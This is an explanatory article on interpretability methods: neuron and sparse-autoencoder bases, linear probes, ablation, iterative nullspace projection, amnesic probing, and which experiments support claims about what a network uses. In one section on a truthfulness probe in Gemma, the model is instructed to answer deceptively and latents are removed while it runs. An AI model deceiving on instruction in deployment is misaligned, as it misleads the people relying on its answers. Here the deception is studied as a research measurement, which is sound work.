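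*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and the vector (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), it adds (0.6, −1.5, 0.3). Zeroing the neuron removes all three numbers, while zeroing dimension 2 of the stream removes the −1.5 and everything other neurons added to that dimension. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that add to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so every neuron could have a clear meaning even if every dimension mixed the contributions of many neurons.

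For years, most researchers doubted that even individual neurons had clear meanings. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions.

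*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate units. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and what is considered a single job. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), quoted Chris Potts of Stanford University calling the essay little more than a hunch.

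Later measurements support part of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. More often, a neuron that activates in unrelated contexts makes the same contribution in each. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

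A model can have neurons that are easy to interpret and still need many of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, chosen separately for each input, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need if the same rise in loss is allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

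This work gives some support for interpreting single dimensions when a classifier is trained on MLP activations, but much less when it is trained on an output embedding or the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has much more need for compression. Even dimensions that are processed separately may still be hard to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons describe the embeddings of AlexNet, which uses ReLU, less well than principal components do.

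### Sparse autoencoders as another set of axes

If the given axes are mixtures, an analyst can try to learn better ones. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + c + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, c is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The numbers fᵢ(x), called *latents*, are never negative, and most are zero for any one input. Training makes the error small while keeping few latents active. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a small language model. That is 64 times the 512 dimensions of the model's activations.

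For a linear classifier on x, the arithmetic of ablation hardly changes. Latent i contributes fᵢ(x)(w·vᵢ) to the score, and zeroing it subtracts that amount. If the latent is 3 and w·vᵢ is 0.8, the score falls by 2.4. The error term ε(x) also adds w·ε(x) to the score, which no latent accounts for, so an analyst should check how much the classifier's accuracy depends on that term.

The axes an autoencoder learns aren't unique. There are more latents than embedding dimensions, so a different autoencoder may divide the same embedding differently. Latents can also be correlated, so all the difficulties with redundancy remain.

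Marks and colleagues found that a model's behaviour depended on far fewer autoencoder latents than neurons. In a test of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, about 100 latents and error terms explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained half. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, concluded instead that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents. Different definitions of a neuron may explain part of the disagreement. Marks and colleagues counted any dimension of a model's activations as a neuron, even with no nonlinear function before it, whereas Arora and colleagues studied only MLP neurons.

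### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used latents to remove a shortcut from a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained linear classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

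For Pythia-70M, they found 67 latents in various layers that strongly affected the classifier, examined the texts that activated each one, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. They set these to zero inside the network, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They did the same with 43 of 46 latents in the larger Gemma-2-2B. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, where accuracy for gender should be near 50% if the classifier ignores gender.

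| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random latents zeroed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Neurons replaced by their means | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Irrelevant latents zeroed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Irrelevant latents zeroed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
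| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The retrained classifiers did as well as ones trained on balanced data, though they had never seen an example of a male nurse or a female professor. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons, so they chose them automatically using the balanced labels. The neurons did worse despite this unfair advantage. Those that carried gender also helped to identify the profession.

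But the task may be too easy to show that latents are needed. A later re-analysis of the Pythia experiment zeroed only the 10 latents just after the word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, and profession accuracy reached 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training texts, then training an ordinary probe on an early layer, gave 93.7% without an autoencoder. Gender in these biographies is mostly indicated by a few words. SHIFT still worked, but a harder test would use a shortcut that can't be removed by deleting words.

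### Do latents make better classifiers?

Latents don't generally improve a classifier's accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on latents with ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the raw activations. The comparison covered 113 two-class datasets and mainly used activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, the researchers took the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes and trained an L1-regularised logistic regression on them.

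For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, as a practitioner would, and recorded its test score. Adding latent probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score and brought no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce or one class was rare. With mislabelled training data, latent probes on average did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. They also often did worse on test texts that differed from the training texts, for example in language. The reason to use latents is therefore that people may be able to interpret them.

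In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on latents to predict whether an AI agent needs an external tool, such as a database search, for its next step. They accepted lower accuracy than probes on the raw activations achieved, in exchange for latents with readable labels, such as "numbers and numerical data". The latent probes were right 75.3% of the time for the language model GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B.

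Tatsat and Shater tested which latents mattered by zeroing the highest-ranked ones without retraining. With GPT-OSS, removing ten latents flipped 4 of 10 decisions and changed the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. With Gemma, removing 200 flipped only 1 of 10. They infer that the GPT-OSS probe relies on a more concentrated signal than the Gemma probe.

Ten decisions per model are too few to measure how often ablation flips a decision. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 74% for 4 out of 10, and under 1% to 45% for 1 out of 10. The changes in probability suggest a real difference between the probes, but it may come from how Tatsat and Shater trained them. The GPT-OSS probe used an L1 penalty and 200 latents, while the Gemma probe used 2,000 latents and an elastic net, which spreads weight more evenly over correlated inputs. Training both probes with the same penalty and number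 of latents, then ablating them on several hundred steps, would show whether the models themselves differ.

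## Does the network itself use the dimensions the classifier uses?

The network does not necessarily use the same dimensions. A classifier added after training can depend on a dimension that the network's later layers ignore, as in the duplicated label example, and ablating the classifier's input cannot show whether this has happened.

The exception is a classifier that is the network's last layer, as in Fukuhata and Kano's fine-tuned BERT. The classifier's output is then the network's output, so if ablating a dimension lowers the classifier's performance, it lowers the network's too.

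For any other classifier, the analyst has to change the value inside the running network. The analyst must apply the probe and make the replacement on the same list of numbers, and mistakes here are easy to miss. Jiang notes that each block of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, returns its activations in two parts that have to be added together. Storing only one part gives a list that differs from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

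### Groups of units in image networks

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared the information probes can decode with the information the network needs for classification in four image-recognition networks: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each layer and each class of image, such as bookcases, they measured how strongly every unit responded to that class and to other images. They then sorted the units into 16 equal groups by selectivity (the difference between the two responses) and average activity.

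They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they set each whole group to zero inside the network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

Probes did best on the most selective groups, including groups that responded less to the class than to other images. But removing a selective group usually did little damage unless its units were also highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing the most selective and most active group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in the other two networks some less selective groups mattered too.

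Some of this damage may come from the intercept problem, since very active units have large average values. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of it does.

Hayne and colleagues also cite Donnelly and Roegiest's work on the sentiment neuron as a case where removing a selective neuron had a negligible effect. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained a classifier without the neuron and left the network unchanged, so their result isn't evidence about what the network uses.

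### A truthfulness probe in Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues found little overlap between the autoencoder latents that a truthfulness probe weights heavily and those that most affect Gemma's answers. To test what each set did, they gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and removed 16 latents at a time while it ran.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
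|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Model's output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents most aligned with the probe's weights moved the probe's score three times as much as the shared latents did, but changed only half as many answers.

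The probe was still a useful guide. The 16 latents in the top row were chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active a latent is as well as on its weight. Removing them changed nearly as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction did (18.1%). Ranking by weight alone failed, and it also gave the wrong order in the three-dimensional worked example.

The number of latents removed also matters. When Tiwari and colleagues removed shared latents cumulatively, starting with the most important, the share of changed answers rose to 31% after 96 latents, then fell to 10% after all 126. The last 30 had been pushing the model in the opposite direction from the first 96. The average lead of "True" over "False" fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then recovered to 1.87. The model gave confident, valid answers throughout. Removing all 126 at once would have made the shared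 latents look about a third as important as the first 96 alone.

In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. So the shared latents push the model towards answering "True", but they may not encode which statements are true. The main results come from one layer of one model.

Which latents a probe uses can depend on the strength of its penalty. A logistic regression probe was 98% to 100% accurate on its training data at every penalty strength tried, but its top 30 latents under the strongest penalty had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with its top 30 under no penalty.

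### Removing one direction rarely removes the information

Changing the network while it runs can also give misleading results if the same information survives elsewhere in the layer. Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks with 128-dimensional activations: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. The networks learned three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even (parity), computing the running result of a series of rearrangements of three objects (S3), and tracking how deeply nested the current bracket is (Dyck).

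The experiment removes the probe's direction, not a single coordinate. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the activations h become

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

For example, if ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·ŵ = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's weights give h′ a score of zero. If ŵ points along one axis, the formula is the same as zero ablation of that dimension.

Removing the direction disabled the original probe but left the information in the activations. Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and in 58 of 60 runs its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

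With the direction removed, the network lost between 0 and 4.9% of its accuracy above chance on Parity and S3. A separate control experiment in the same paper found much larger drops on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of this effect is uncertain. On Dyck, the network lost close to a third of its accuracy above chance, although the new probe lost nothing.

Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one can establish whether the network needs the information. A large drop does show that the network depends on the direction, because the later layers are frozen and cannot switch to another copy of the information as a new probe can. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) make this point in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* to explain why they never train their checking probes on altered activations, because they want to know what the network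 already uses, not what it could learn to use. If a new probe succeeds, the information is available elsewhere. The two results differ in much the same way as the fixed-weight drop and the refit drop.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may also differ from the layer where removing the probe's direction reduces the network's performance most. In a pretrained 24-layer Mamba fine-tuned on Dyck, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), but removing its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%. Removing the probe's direction four layers earlier reduced performance by 46%.

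### Iterative nullspace projection

If one direction isn't enough, an analyst can keep removing directions until no linear classifier works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method, called *iterative nullspace projection*, to remove attributes such as gender from embeddings. The nullspace of a classifier is the set of embeddings to which its weights give a score of zero. With two classes, the steps are:

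1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove the direction of its weight vector from every embedding, using the formula above.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class.

With more than two classes, each round can remove several directions. Each new classifier finds directions at right angles to those already removed, so the result after n single-direction rounds is

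Px = x − Σᵢ (x·ŵᵢ)ŵᵢ

If a classifier uses only the first copy of a duplicated label, the first round turns (y, y) into (0, y), and the second round removes the remaining copy.

The method removes only information that a linear classifier can use. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it for 35 rounds to GloVe word embeddings, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same altered embeddings still reached 85.0%. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might be able to use information the method leaves behind.

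### Amnesic probing and its controls

*Amnesic probing* applies this erasure inside a network and measures the effect on its own task. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. BERT's original accuracy was about 94% because it could see the word in the input. As a control, they removed as many random directions as the erasure had removed.

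| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
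| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Without the random-removal control, the results would be hard to interpret, because BERT's accuracy falls as the number of removed directions rises. Fine part of speech is the clearest case. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 44 points more than random removal did. For grammatical relations the difference is only 5 points, because removing 738 of an embedding's 768 directions leaves little of it.

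Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT. They tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation, but one of them, phrase boundaries, was easy for a probe to read and could be erased without harming the network.

The second control gave BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

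The result of the random control depends heavily on how many directions the erasure removes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and needed 765 projections to erase fine-grained part of speech. Removing the same number of random directions left BERT with 4.9% accuracy, compared with 14.6% after erasing the property. Random removal also reduced accuracy more than erasure did for grammatical relations.

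*Mean projection*, an erasure method that removes fewer directions, avoided the problem. It removes one direction for each class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the other classes. For fine part of speech, removing these 45 directions lowered BERT's accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. This is much better evidence that BERT's output layer uses part of speech.

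### Erasing whole subspaces in Jiang's networks

Jiang repeated the earlier test, using nullspace projection to erase many directions instead of one. On Parity and S3, this removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of network and task. Erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The networks therefore depended heavily on the information the probes could read, although removing a single direction had suggested otherwise.

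Part of this result was predictable. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang erased the information at the last of the four layers, where only the output stage remains. The output stage predicts the same label as the probe, so removing information that probes can detect was likely to harm it. The transformer on Dyck is a better test of whether later layers use the information, because Jiang erased it in the first layer. Removing 32 directions there reduced performance by 83%, compared with 4% for random directions.

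The erasure was also often incomplete. For the LSTM on Parity, removing 100 directions eliminated 97% of the network's accuracy above chance, but a new probe still scored 86%. Jiang rejects single-direction ablation as a test of necessity because the information remains afterward, and the same objection applies here. The result shows that the network depends on those 100 directions, but not that it would fail if all the information were removed.

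Mamba on Parity was the exception among the ten combinations. Its loss averaged 46%, with a standard deviation of 40 points across four training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4% (chance is 50%) but did not reduce the network's performance. A nonlinear step, such as the normalisation before the output layer, might make the label readable again.

In larger pretrained models, 256 directions were usually too few to finish the erasure, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance. The partial erasure still reduced accuracy above chance on Parity by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. Results again varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 35 and 19 points. In the single-direction test on the same task, the drop for Mamba-130M had been only 0.02%.

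### When removing information changes nothing

Unchanged accuracy after an erasure may not mean that the network doesn't use the erased information. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference on a task where the features that determine the answer are known. The network predicts whether one sentence implies another that differs only in one noun phrase. "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see a dog" doesn't imply "I didn't see an animal". The answer depends on only two features, which are how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference.

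They erased the features from the input to the network's own classification head. In one version of the language model RoBERTa, which scored 79.8%, erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3 points. Erasing the correct answer lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.6 points, although it lowered a new probe's accuracy at predicting that answer from 78% to 41%.

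The model must have used something related to the correct answer, so the method failed to remove it. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that erasing a property with two or three classes removes too few directions from a large, redundant embedding. Nonlinearity may also contribute. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final classification layer as linear, but RoBERTa's standard classification head has a nonlinear layer before it, which could recover information that linear probes miss.

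This weakens Elazar and colleagues' claim that BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase boundaries, since they removed only 22 and 36 directions for the two phrase-boundary properties. Rozanova and colleagues instead propose a keep-only test inside the network, in which only the probe's directions are kept. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the correct answer or for the relation between the phrases. Random directions gave erratic results, and as few as three sometimes matched the full embedding's accuracy, so one random draw is not an adequate control.

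Another option is to change the information instead of deleting it. Antverg and Belinkov found that, in most of their tests, zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 of multilingual BERT did not affect its output. They then took 50 dimensions whose values differed greatly between masculine and feminine Spanish words and shifted those values towards the opposite gender. After this change, BERT predicted the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, and its total error rate was 49%. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions gave an error rate of 1%.

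The shifts were up to eight times the difference between the class means, so they may have pushed values far outside their normal range. The results show that changing these dimensions affects BERT's output, but not how much BERT uses them in ordinary text. Shifting the dimensions chosen by differences in class means usually changed the output most, although the two classifier-based rankings were usually better for probing.

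Canby and colleagues also found that changing a property works better than removing it. They intervened on BERT's last-layer encoding of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used separate probes to measure how completely each method altered that property and how well it preserved another. On a scale from 0 to 1, nullspace projection, which removes the property, scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preservation. Pushing activations across the same classifiers' boundaries, which switches the property to its opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. The comparison may understate how well removal works, because a perfect completeness score requires the probe to give exactly even odds on erased activations, which it was never trained on.

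### Which experiment each claim needs

To show that the network doesn't use some information, the analyst has to find a zero drop when that information is removed, and also show that the method causes damage when it removes something the network is known to use. The second check failed in Rozanova and colleagues' experiment.

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The network's output depends on dimension 17 | Replace dimension 17 with its mean in the running network, and compare the effect with that of other dimensions of similar variance |
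| The network uses dimension 17 to represent the class | Shift its value towards the other class, within its normal range, and check that the output changes in that respect and no other |
| The network needs the class information at this layer | Erase the information, confirm that new linear and nonlinear probes score at chance, and compare the damage with that from many random subspaces of the same size |
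| The network doesn't use the information at this layer | Find no damage after the same complete erasure, and confirm that the method does cause damage when it erases information the network is known to use |
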